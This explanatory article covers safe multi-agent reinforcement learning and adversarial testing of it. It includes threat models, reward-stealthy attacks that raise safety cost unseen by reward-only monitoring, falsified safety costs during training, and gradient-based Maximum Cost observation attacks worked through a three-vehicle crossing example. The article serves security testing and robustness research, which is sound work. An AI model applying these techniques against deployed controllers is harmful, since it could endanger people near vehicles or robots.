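# Testing safe multi-agent reinforcement learning with adversarial attackers

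## How a team is trained to stay within a safety limit

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to do a shared task while keeping a measured amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Researchers develop it for vehicle fleets, drone swarms and robots whose joints have separate controllers. Adversarial testers deliberately interfere with such a team and measure how much more unsafe its behaviour becomes. They may alter what one program perceives, take over a team member, or place a hostile participant in the same environment. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) introduced two of the field's standard training algorithms in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) describe their study, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, as the first to attack teams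 trained this way.

The agents are the learning programs. At every time step, each agent receives an observation from its sensors, and its policy turns that observation into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities over actions rather than a single action. Together, the agents' actions change the state of the environment and produce a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a safety cost, which is above zero when agents do something unsafe, such as colliding or exceeding a speed limit. An episode is one complete run of the task.

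Safe methods keep the safety cost separate from the reward and set a limit on the cost, because subtracting the cost from the reward, as much published work does, causes two problems. Du, Gou and Cai argue in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) that such a penalty competes with the positive rewards, so even the best possible policy may still be unsafe. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Zhang, So and colleagues report in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) that small penalties give policies that break the safety rule and large ones give policies that do the task badly.

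### Three vehicles at a crossing

In one example, three vehicles meet at a crossing without traffic lights. Vehicle A drives east, B drives north, and C drives west in a lane 3 metres north of A's, so B must cross both their paths. A step lasts half a second, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Each vehicle observes its own position and speed and has sensor estimates of the other two. Its action is how hard to accelerate or brake.

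The team earns 10 points when a vehicle gets 8 metres past the centre of the crossing, and loses 0.1 for every step the vehicle takes to get there. The safety cost is 1 for each step in which any two vehicles are closer than 2 metres, and 0 otherwise. The cost limit is 2 per episode.

In one clean episode (one with no attacker present) A goes first at 4 metres per second, B slows down but arrives a little early, and C holds back until B has passed. Around the critical moment the distances, in metres, are these:

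| Step | A to B | A to C | B to C | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 0 |

No two vehicles come within 2 metres of each other at any other step. A gets clear at step 9, B at step 11 and C at step 15. The reward is 30 − 0.1 × (9 + 11 + 15) = 26.5, and the safety cost is 1, which is under the limit.

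### The constrained Markov game

The formal model of such a problem is the constrained Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states and actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a reward function, and safety costs with their limits. Writing π for the policies of all the agents together, Zhu and colleagues state the training problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\le c^i\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

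Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action of all agents, $R$ is the team's reward, $C^i$ is the safety cost of agent $i$, and $c^i$ is that agent's cost limit. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. In the configurations that Zhu and colleagues used, γ was 0.99 for three algorithms and 0.96 for the fourth. A near miss fifty steps ahead counts about 0.61 times as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.99, and about 0.13 times as much when γ is 0.96.

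Papers differ on what an agent's cost depends on. In the original formulation by Gu and colleagues, it depends on the state and that agent's own action, so other agents affect it only later, through the states they bring about. They give the example of a car that runs a red light, which puts nobody else in danger at that instant, but the resulting traffic may cause hazards soon after. Zhu and colleagues let the cost depend on the joint action, which suits the crossing better because a distance always involves two vehicles. The crossing is also simpler than the general game because all three vehicles share one cost, counted once, and one limit. Episodes are short, so there is no discounting (γ = 1).

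The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expectation, the average over the many ways an episode can go. A team with an average cost of 1 per episode satisfies a limit of 2 even if one episode in a hundred has a cost of 10.

### Training together, acting separately

Most of these methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm uses information from every agent to fit critics, which are learned estimates of an action's consequences. A reward critic estimates future reward and a cost critic estimates future safety cost. For example, a cost critic's value of 3 for "A and B accelerate, C waits" is an estimate that the team will spend three steps under 2 metres if the vehicles take those actions now and follow their usual policies afterwards. In the algorithms of Gu and colleagues, the team has one reward critic and each agent has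 its own cost critics. Each policy network takes only its own agent's observation as input.

After training, the policies run without the critics. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, each from its own observation, so no vehicle knows what the other two are about to do. Gu and colleagues point out that joint actions can be dangerous even when each agent is individually safe, as when two cars enter an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Some methods let agents exchange messages to reduce this problem. In the basic scheme, agents coordinate by relying on patterns they learnt in training. For example, C waits because B usually goes. The running team does not recompute the expected cost or check the joint action against the limit.

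### Four ways to enforce the limit

MAPPO-Lagrangian and HASAC-Lag work by putting a price on safety cost. The price is a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and the agents learn to maximise reward minus λ times cost. What separates this from a fixed penalty is that λ changes during training. In HASAC-Lag the rule, as Zhu and colleagues give it, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-c)\big),$$

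where $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost per episode, $c$ is the limit and η is a small step size. With η = 0.1 and the crossing's limit of 2, a measured cost of 5 raises λ by 0.3, and a measured cost of 1 lowers it by 0.1. Once λ reaches 3, a single step under 2 metres costs the team as much as thirty steps of waiting by one vehicle, and B has good reason to brake earlier. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, read the multiplier in the same way: a high final value means that the agents gave up a lot of reward to bring that cost down.

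MAPPO-Lagrangian trains the agents on fresh episodes from their current policies, while HASAC-Lag reuses stored experience. MAPPO-Lagrangian updates the agents one after another in random order and clips each update, which removes the gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion (20 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' configuration). HASAC-Lag adds the cost term to HASAC, an algorithm Liu, Zhong and colleagues present in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. HASAC trains agents to keep some randomness in their actions so that they continue exploring.

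A penalty discourages unsafe behaviour but does not rule it out. Gu and colleagues gave MAPPO-Lagrangian five optimisation steps per update, and they note that early in training this can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the method does not guarantee hard safety constraints.

MACPO, the other algorithm of Gu and colleagues, puts the limit into each update as a condition. For one agent, let Δθ be the change to the parameters of its policy network. The algorithm solves

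$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad d+b^\top\Delta\theta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ describe how reward and cost respond to small parameter changes, and $d$ is the current expected cost minus the limit. If the vehicles currently average 1.7 against a limit of 2, then $d$ is −0.3, and the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 0.3. The last condition defines the trust region, where $H$ measures how fast the action probabilities shift. This condition keeps the new policy close to the old one because the predictions from $g$ and $b$ are accurate only near the old one. If the approximations still produce a policy over the limit, MACPO takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward.

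Keeping every agent's policy update small also lets each agent check its own constraint without knowing the details of the others' updates. Gu and colleagues prove that an agent's new expected cost is at most the sum of its old cost, the change predicted from its own update, and a term that grows with how far all the agents' policies have moved. They use this bound to prove their main theorem, that reward never falls and every constraint holds at every training iteration.

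The theorem covers an idealised procedure that uses exact values for every state and action and bounds policy change in the worst state. MACPO instead estimates values from samples and bounds the average change. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a later paper on dividing joint constraints among agents, lists sampling error, local approximation and finite line searches as reasons practical updates do not guarantee that the constraint holds on every trajectory. Du and colleagues add that the theory leaves out local observations, which are all an agent has when it runs.

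WCMASAC changes what the limit applies to. Its designers, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, argue that an average says too little when a few episodes go very badly. They limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share ω of outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,C \mid C\ge F^{-1}(1-\omega)\,\big]\le c,$$

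where $C$ is the accumulated cost and $F^{-1}(1-\omega)$ is the cost level that marks off the worst share. At ω = 1 this is the ordinary expectation, and values near 0 are strict. To estimate the tail, the cost critic has to learn the whole distribution of future cost and not only its mean. The idea comes from work on single agents, where *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* gives the same reason for it. The rest of WCMASAC resembles HASAC-Lag, including the multiplier and the reward for randomness. When Liu, Yuan and colleagues made ω smaller, safety improved substantially and reward tended to fall.

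Without an attacker, the four algorithms' results vary considerably between studies. On simulated robots, Gu and colleagues found that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought costs to zero or nearly zero. Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested six simulated robots with a speed limit and found that MACPO exceeded the limit in most tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian occasionally exceeded it in three, while WCMASAC stayed within it in all six. Zhu and colleagues trained all four on a task with simulated robot hands. The cost per episode without an attacker was 66.1 for MACPO, which has the strongest theorem, 26.9 for HASAC-Lag, 7.2 for WCMASAC, and 0.0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, which has no hard guarantee. The tasks and settings differ, so these results do not settle which algorithm is safest, but they make it unwise to infer a particular team's safety from its training algorithm alone.

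### An average limit and safety at every step

Suppose that 90 of 100 clean episodes at the crossing go like the one in the table, with a cost of 1, and that in the other 10, two vehicles stop nose to nose for eight steps, with a cost of 8. The mean cost is 1.7, so the team satisfies its limit of 2. The worst 5 per cent of episodes average 8, so the team fails a CVaR limit of 2 with ω = 0.05. If the rule is that no two vehicles may ever come within 2 metres, all 100 episodes fail. The CVaR limit is weaker than that rule, because a team with exactly two near-miss steps in every episode would pass it at any ω.

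Zhang and colleagues define safety strictly, as zero violations, because they say real robots need it. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, requires every agent to stay out of its unsafe region at every step. Enforcing this by setting the cost limit to zero in the usual training problem works badly with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Safety cost is never negative, so measured cost minus a limit of zero is never negative either, and λ can rise but never fall. As λ grows, so do the policy updates, and training becomes unstable.

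Def-MARL replaces the multiplier with a ceiling z on the task cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. For a given z, the policy minimises the larger of two quantities, the worst safety violation and the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. The agents then look for the smallest z at which neither quantity is above zero. Because z is subtracted rather than multiplied, a large z does not make the training updates larger. Across eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious baseline and performed the tasks about as well as the most aggressive one. On small quadcopters, it completed two collaborative tasks with a 100 per cent safety rate. Another approach is to use a safety filter, which overrides a policy's unsafe actions as it runs.

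Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, share the complaint about averages and add that a state can be safe now even though a later violation is unavoidable. Suppose A approaches a stationary vehicle at 4 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. At a distance of 3 metres it has broken no rule, but even if it brakes fully it will stop 1 metre away, which is too close. Li and Azizan therefore have the agents learn the controlled invariant set, the states from which the team can stay safe indefinitely. Each agent learns one policy for finding that set and another for the task. The task policy pursues reward inside the set and tries only to reduce violations outside it.

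They prove that this procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, a point at which no agent can do better by changing its own policy within the constraints. The proof assumes that the same state and actions always lead to the same next state. For complex systems, they approximate the procedure with neural networks. In their benchmark tests, this version earned more reward and committed fewer violations than existing methods. It did not eliminate violations, so a team trained for safety at every step still needs to be tested.

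## Defining the threat: what the attacker controls, knows and wants

An attack disrupts a safe team when it raises the team's safety cost. Making the team perform badly is different, and can even make it safer. Suppose that an attacker makes all three vehicles stop well short of the crossing until the episode ends. No vehicle earns its 10 points, each loses 0.1 points at every one of the 20 steps, and the reward falls from 26.5 to −6. The safety cost also falls, from 1 to 0. Now suppose that the attacker instead makes B drive slightly faster, so that B passes within 2 metres of A for two steps and of C for two more, and gets clear at step 10 instead of step 11. The reward rises from 26.5 to 26.6, but the safety cost rises from 1 to 4, twice the limit. An operator who watched only the reward would investigate the stopped vehicles but not the near misses.

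Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, tested attacks on single simulated robots. One attack, maximal action difference (MAD), alters observations to change the robot's action as much as possible. It lowered reward well but failed to raise safety cost, perhaps because a robot that does its task badly stays away from the risky regions. In a task that rewards a car for driving in a circle, MAD did worse than random noise.

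Most published attacks on teams target reward, so their results alone don't show how safe a team is. A tester needs a threat model that states what the attacker controls, knows and wants.

### What the attacker controls

An observation attack leaves the vehicles and the road alone and changes what a policy receives as input. The attacker replaces agent $i$'s true observation $s^i$ with $\hat s^i = s^i + \delta^i$, where the size of $\delta^i$ may not exceed ε, the perturbation budget. For B, the change might move A's estimated position 40 centimetres forward, so that B's policy takes the gap for a wider one and brakes less. What happens next depends on where the vehicles really are and what B really does. With $M$ for the set of compromised agents and $U$ for the benign ones, Zhu and colleagues write the attacked team's policy as

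$$\tilde\pi_\delta(\mathbf a\mid s)=\prod_{i\in M}\pi^i(a^i\mid \hat s^i)\;\prod_{j\in U}\pi^j(a^j\mid s^j).$$

Every compromised agent still runs its own trained policy, so if agent B's policy brakes on every observation within ε of the true one, no observation attack bounded by ε can make B accelerate.

The access an attacker needs depends on whether it must read the data as well as alter it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) compares reading and altering observations to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder sits on the link between two devices. It compares altering them without reading them to spoofing GPS or lidar (a laser range sensor). At the crossing, a man-in-the-middle attacker would need access to B's internal network, while a spoofer might need only a roadside transmitter.

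If the vehicles radio their observations to one another, the attacker can target the messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker who alters some of the messages that a single agent receives. It distinguishes this from broadcast attacks, which alter what every agent receives, and from the injection of new messages. An attacker targeting only B could change A's reported position in the copy sent to B, while C receives the true one. An attacker injecting messages could report a fourth vehicle that does not exist. Both need access to the radio link, and B's own sensors keep working.

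The damage depended heavily on what the messages contained. Standen and colleagues tested attacks in a simulated road network with four junctions and up to 20 vehicles. When the vehicles shared their full observations, the attacks raised collisions per episode from 0.14 to as many as 22. When the vehicles had instead learnt to exchange short codes, using a method called RIAL, collisions rose from 0.16 to at most 0.67, and the altered codes rarely changed what a vehicle did. These teams had no separate safety cost or cost limit. The attacks aimed to lower reward, and they did so mainly by causing collisions, each of which took 10 points off the reward.

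The same tests show that an attack can change an agent's action without doing harm. Against the vehicles that shared observations, one attack changed the victim's action at every step it attacked, but collisions never rose above 0.17. For example, a vehicle that stops for no reason on an empty stretch of road endangers nobody. Standen and colleagues therefore distinguish an attack's success, meaning that the action changed, from its impact on the system.

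An attacker who seizes a team member chooses its actions directly. With control of C's steering and brakes, gained through a malicious software update or a dishonest operator, for example, the attacker can drive C into B's path even if C's trained policy would have braked on every plausible observation. Comparisons of results should account for what each attacker controls. Zhu and colleagues point out that an earlier attack, AMI, needs direct control of a team member, while another, Wolfpack, needs access to the teammates that help the agent it attacks first. Both attacks were evaluated mainly by lost reward.

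A hostile agent outside the team can attack without access to the team's machines. For example, a fourth vehicle, D, could creep over the line so that B brakes and stops in A's path. Researchers call a policy trained to make others fail in this way an adversarial policy. D is really there and every sensor reading is true, so checks for falsified data would find nothing. But D can affect the team only through what its members see it do, and it has to obey the same physics.

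An attacker may be able to alter both the input and the output of a policy. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes such an attack, short for state-action joint attack. At each step, the attacker picks victims at random and searches for a small change to their observations that leads to actions with a low predicted reward, far from the original actions. It then searches for a small change to the actions that the policies choose from these false observations. Observations and actions have separate budgets, 0.02 and 0.05 in the main tests. At the crossing, the attacker would slightly shift B's estimate of A's position, then add a little acceleration to the command that B's policy sends to the motor. SAJA assumes a strong attacker, because access to both the sensor feed and the motor commands gives nearly full control of the vehicle.

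SAJA's measured effect on reward is modest. In a simulated chase with three pursuers, attacking all three cut the team's reward from 194.7 to 175.4, or 9.9 per cent, the largest drop in the tests. Random changes of the same size to observations and actions cut it to 177.2, so SAJA's careful search added little to the effect of random noise. SAJA still lowered reward further than either of its halves alone in 10 of 12 settings. It also needed smaller changes, since a budget of 0.03 each for observations and actions had about the same effect as 0.08 on actions alone.

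Guo and colleagues also attacked teams with existing defences. One defended three-agent team lost 6.9 per cent of its reward, while its undefended counterpart lost 5.4 per cent. They attribute the larger loss to the defended team's better-trained networks, which give the attacker more accurate guidance. The defended team still earned slightly more reward under attack (130.7 against 127.3), so the percentages make the defence look worse than it was. None of these tests measured a safety cost. The same procedure would target near misses if it used a cost critic instead of the reward critic and searched for high values instead of low ones.

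Poisoning happens while the team is still learning. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) reviews attackers who change the reward before an agent receives it, attackers who change the action before the environment receives it, and attackers who control one of the learners. All of them need access to the training system, such as the simulator or its logs. Andam and colleagues note that this access is not always feasible, and they consider teams more exposed once deployed.

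In safe training, a poisoner can also falsify the safety cost. Under the HASAC-Lag rule, a true cost of 4 at the crossing should raise the penalty weight λ. If the attacker makes the simulator report a cost of 1, λ falls instead, and the vehicles learn that near misses carry little penalty. They finish training with a record of compliance even though they have learned to cut in. Comparing the team's cost with and without an attacker would not expose the problem, because the team now drives dangerously even when no attacker is present. The tester would have to measure the cost without an attacker again, using equipment that the poisoner could not reach.

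### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victims' policies and critics, including the network weights. It can calculate how a small shift in B's reading of A's position would change B's acceleration, and how the new acceleration would change the expected safety cost. A black-box attacker has neither the policies nor the critics. Grey-box loosely means partial access, and authors disagree about what it covers. Zhu and colleagues use it for an attacker who records a team's behaviour and trains a substitute network on the records, while Andam and colleagues class the same method as black-box. A tester should therefore list exactly what the attacker had, because the label alone is ambiguous.

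Andam and colleagues rank attackers by how plausible their knowledge is. The least plausible attacker has the policy's weights. The next has a record of observations and the actions that followed, which is enough to train an imitation of the policy. A third sees observations but no actions. The most restricted attacker sees neither and knows only the number of agents, the length of each observation and the range of its values. A threat model that assumes less knowledge covers more real attackers but gives them less information to use.

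White-box access is a strong assumption when it includes the critics. The vehicles at the crossing run without critics, which stay with whoever trained the team, so a thief who took B's computer would get B's policy but no estimate of safety cost. Zhu and colleagues also let their attacker see the global state, which no single vehicle sees. Their attacker would in effect need access to the developer's files and a view of the whole crossing.

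Testers still have good reasons to start with this unlikely attacker. Zhu and colleagues describe white-box attacks as a tool for security audits, because weaker tests may miss vulnerabilities, and Standen and colleagues also assume a strong attacker to explore the worst case. The tester usually has the networks already, so they need no extra work to get access. Real attackers may also learn more over time, since files leak and an observer can collect enough records to train an imitation of the networks. A team that passes only because the attacker lacked this knowledge may then become unsafe, even if its code stays the same.

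However, a white-box result can exaggerate the present danger. If B fails only against an attacker with access to the cost critic, the operator has a less urgent problem than if B fails against someone with a roadside transmitter. When a white-box attack breaks the limit, the tester should remove the attacker's knowledge step by step to find where the attack stops working.

Passing a white-box test does not prove safety either, because the attack may have been weak. The SAJA attack lowered the reward of one six-agent team by at most 2.4 per cent. That team was badly trained, earning 33.7 without an attack where another algorithm earned 311.6 on the same task, and Guo and colleagues conclude that its networks gave the attack no useful information. Some of the attacks that Standen and colleagues tested helped their victims, raising reward in a navigation task from 1.56 to about 2. These attacks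 relied on the victims' own estimates of which actions were bad, and those estimates were evidently wrong. An attacker can therefore do at least as much damage as a white-box test measures, and possibly more.

### What the attacker wants

Liu, Guo and colleagues defined two properties of an attack on a single safe agent, and Zhu and colleagues extended them to teams. Let $J_C(\pi)=\sum_i J_C^i(\pi)$ be the team's expected safety cost, added up over its members, and $J_R(\pi)$ its expected reward. For an attack that turns the clean policy $\pi$ into $\tilde\pi_\delta$, the rise in cost and the loss of reward are

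$$\Delta_C=J_C(\tilde\pi_\delta)-J_C(\pi),\qquad \Delta_R=J_R(\pi)-J_R(\tilde\pi_\delta).$$

The attack is effective if $\Delta_C>0$. It has reward stealthiness if $\Delta_R\le\eta_R$, where $\eta_R$ is the largest loss of reward that the people monitoring the team would tolerate. Liu, Guo and colleagues allowed no loss, which amounts to $\eta_R=0$, and Zhu and colleagues used that value in their experiments.

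The second condition is included because a sudden drop in reward may warn the operator. In image recognition research, a stealthy attack is usually one whose altered input a person would not notice, which the perturbation budget already covers here. Reward stealthiness hides an attack only from an operator who monitors reward alone. An operator who also logged near misses would have a good chance of spotting it.

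Put together, the two properties give the attacker's problem as Zhu and colleagues state it:

$$\max_{\{\delta_t^i\}}\; J_C(\tilde\pi_\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_t^i\|_p\le\epsilon\ \text{ for } i\in M,\ t\ge 0,\qquad J_R(\tilde\pi_\delta)\ge J_R(\pi)-\eta_R.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of a change, and the set $M$ contains $m$ agents, where $m$ is the agent budget. The attacker maximises cost while keeping reward above a floor, which is nearly the reverse of the team's training problem of maximising reward while keeping cost under a ceiling.

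Suppose that every clean episode at the crossing matches the one in the table, with a reward of 26.5 and a cost of 1, and that $\eta_R$ is 1. The attack that hurries B along has $\Delta_C=3$ and $\Delta_R=-0.1$, so it is effective and stealthy. A more violent attack might make B and C stop in front of each other for eight steps. This would raise the cost to 9, but B would not get clear until step 19 and C would run out of time, reducing the reward to 15.2. With $\Delta_R=11.3$, this attack is not stealthy, so the attacker has to settle for the smaller rise in cost. Stopping all three vehicles gives $\Delta_C=-1$, so it is not effective.

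Attack algorithms do not necessarily enforce the reward condition as they run. Zhu and colleagues check it afterwards by comparing the mean reward under attack with the clean mean. If the crossing's reward normally varies by 2 points from day to day, nobody will notice a loss of 1, so requiring $\eta_R=0$ would exclude attacks that could go undetected in practice.

### Where the definitions fall short

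An effective attack can leave the team within its limit. If the average cost at the crossing rises from 0.5 to 1.5, then $\Delta_C=1$ and the attack counts as effective, although the team still satisfies its limit of 2. A rise from 1.9 to 2.1 is a fifth as large but breaks the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues prove, for a suitably broad class of policies, that when breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy has an expected cost equal to the limit. Any increase in that policy's expected cost is therefore a violation, which gives them a theoretical reason to care about any rise.

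Trained policies often stay somewhat below the cost limit, and those that Liu, Guo and colleagues attacked had clean costs close to zero. Zhu and colleagues report that one compromised agent raised the cost of a team trained with WCMASAC from 7.2 to 13.2, but they give no numerical limit for the task, so readers cannot tell whether the attack took the team from safe to unsafe. Reporting the attacked cost and the limit alongside $\Delta_C$ would show whether it did.

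Adding up the team's cost can also conceal which agent broke its own limit. Suppose that each vehicle at the crossing now has a separate cost, 1 for every step it spends within 2 metres of another vehicle. B has to cross both other paths, so its limit is 2, while A and C have a limit of 1 each. The lanes of A and C are 3 metres apart, so every near miss involves B, and B is never too close to both at once. An attack that makes B keep closer to A and further from C could change the averages like this:

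| | A | B | C | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cost | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Cost under attack | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Cost limit | 1 | 2 | 1 | |

The team total is unchanged, so $\Delta_C=0$ and the attack does not count as effective, yet A is now 50 per cent over its limit. Zhu and colleagues set a limit for each agent in their formal model but report the team total in their results. In some tasks, dividing the total among agents would need an extra rule. Their driving task, for example, adds a cost for each pair of vehicles that are near each other and on course to collide soon, and does not assign it to either vehicle.

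Another problem is that the total mixes a hostile agent's own cost with the cost it causes for others. For example, say each vehicle still has a separate cost, which now also rises by 1 for each step the vehicle spends above the speed limit. If an attacker seizes C and makes it speed for six steps on a clear road, C's cost rises by 6, those of A and B do not change, and $\Delta_C=6$. In an episode where B goes first, the attacker could instead make C stop across B's path, just over 2 metres ahead of it. B then has to halt on A's lane, and A stops within 2 metres of B for three steps. The costs of A and B rise by 3 each, C's does not change, and $\Delta_C$ is again 6. The first case shows only that someone who controls a vehicle can drive it badly, while the second shows that a hostile vehicle can cause two others to end up dangerously close even when their sensors and policies have not been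 tampered with.

A tester who takes over a team member or sends in an outsider should therefore record separately the hostile agent's own violations, its near misses with benign agents, and the near misses of benign agents with each other. For an outsider like D, the cost function may need changing first. D is not on the team, so its speeding does not enter $J_C$, and near misses between D and the team count only if the cost function includes D's position. In an observation attack, the vehicle with falsified sensors is itself a victim, so its cost belongs in the total but is still worth recording separately. In the robot-hand task of Zhu and colleagues, the safety cost depends on the movement of a single finger, and the compromised agents are chosen at random. An attack that happens to include the agent moving that finger can raise the cost directly, while any other attack can affect it only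 through the objects that the hands are holding.

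## Raising safety cost by altering one agent's observations

Zhu and colleagues attack teams through their observations, building on a method that Liu, Guo and colleagues developed for a single agent. A safe policy usually gives up some reward to stay within its safety limit, and an attacker can push it back towards the higher-reward behaviour that breaks the limit. The crossing becomes a single-agent problem if A and C follow fixed policies while only B learns and receives false observations.

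### Why the best safe policy sits on the limit

A policy is feasible if its expected safety cost is at or below the cost limit. The optimal policy is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it has a higher expected reward than the optimal one, and they call a problem tempting if it has such a policy. Every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit, because no feasible policy has a higher expected reward than the optimal one. If the limit is raised far enough, no policy is tempting, and training on reward alone would find a safe policy.

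Temptation is also the condition for the boundary result mentioned earlier, that the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit. To see why it holds, suppose that B's best permitted policy had a cost of 1, against the limit of 2, and a reward of 26.5, while a hastier policy has a cost of 4 and a reward of 26.6. Before each episode B could toss a biased coin and drive hastily for the whole episode with probability

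$$\alpha=\frac{c-J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi^*)}=\frac{2-1}{4-1}=\frac13,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the supposedly best policy and $\pi'$ the hasty one. The mixture has an expected cost of ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, which is permitted, and an expected reward of about 26.53. It beats the supposedly best policy, which therefore was not the best. The same argument works against any policy that leaves part of the limit unused.

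B has to remember the outcome of the toss until the episode ends, so Liu and colleagues prove the result for policies with that extra memory. They expect it to hold without the memory in most environments.

### The Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks

If the optimal policy's cost is already at the limit, the obvious attack is to choose the false observations that raise expected cost the most. Liu and colleagues call this the Maximum Cost (MC) attack. Their Maximum Reward (MR) attack chooses the observations that raise expected reward the most, which the agent's owner also wants. It works because a policy that receives false observations behaves like some other policy in the real environment. If that other policy gets more reward than the optimal one, it is tempting and so breaks the cost limit. An MR attack that raises an optimal policy's reward is therefore always both effective and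 stealthy.

In practice, both attacks use the critics. For a true observation $s$, the MC attack picks

$$\nu_{MC}(s)=\arg\max_{\|\hat s-s\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q_C$ is the cost critic. The MR attack replaces it with the reward critic, $Q_R$. The policy receives the false observation $\hat s$, but the critic receives the true one, because the road itself has not changed. The critic's estimate also assumes that the agent will see the truth from the next step onwards. The attack therefore plans a single false reading at a time and starts again at the next step.

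The search for $\hat s$ follows a gradient. Starting from the true observation, it repeats

$$\hat s^{\,k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big[\hat s^{\,k}+\eta\,\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q_C\big(s,\pi(\hat s^{\,k})\big)\big].$$

The gradient is the slope of the action with respect to the observation, multiplied by the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the action. Proj moves any observation outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed one. Liu and colleagues ran at most 200 repetitions for each observation, with early stopping, and found that the search usually settled within 10 milliseconds.

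### One false reading, step by step

Suppose that B's true observation makes it brake at 2 metres per second squared. The attacker may shift A's estimated position by up to 0.4 metres and A's estimated speed by up to 0.4 metres per second. Near this observation, B brakes 1.5 metres per second squared less for each metre that A appears further ahead, and 0.5 less for each metre per second that A appears faster. The cost critic predicts 0.8 more steps under 2 metres for each metre per second squared of lost braking. The gradient is then 0.8 × (1.5, 0.5) = (1.2, 0.4). With η = 0.25 and constant slopes, the search runs like this:

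| Repetition | Shift in position (m) | Shift in speed (m/s) | B's acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.50 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.30 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −1.25 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.20 | 1.64 |

At the second repetition, the gradient step gives a position shift of 0.60, and the projection cuts it to 0.40. B receives the last reading and brakes at only 1.2. Half a second later, the attacker starts again from the vehicles' new positions.

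The MR attack endangers B only if the reward critic predicts more reward for less braking, in which case it produces the same false reading as MC. If the critic predicts less reward, perhaps because B would end up nose to nose with A, MR shifts both numbers the other way and B brakes at 2.8.

### Attacks that ignore cost

The maximal action difference attack (MAD) uses no critic. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a way to lower reward without relying on critics left over from training, which can be poor guides or unavailable. MAD maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved. If B's policy adds random variation of fixed spread σ to a mean acceleration, the divergence is $(\Delta a)^2/2\sigma^2$, where Δa is the change in the mean.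 In the worked example, braking at 1.2 and braking at 2.8 are both 0.8 away from the true action, so they give the same divergence, although one makes B rush and the other makes it hang back.

An attack that minimises reward often pushes agents toward harmless behaviour, as with the three vehicles that stopped short of the crossing. Liu and colleagues tried such an attack on four of their tasks. It cut a drone's reward by about 82 points, to 265, but the drone's safety cost was zero. The safety cost did not exceed 1.2 on any of the four tasks, against a limit of 5.

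AMAD, an adaptive version of MAD, attacks only when the agent is already in a risky state, which at the standard setting means a state in the top tenth by estimated future cost. At the crossing, it would leave B alone on the approach and interfere near A's path, where a wrong action in either direction is more likely to matter. The drawback is that the attacker again needs a cost estimate.

### What the attacks did to trained robots

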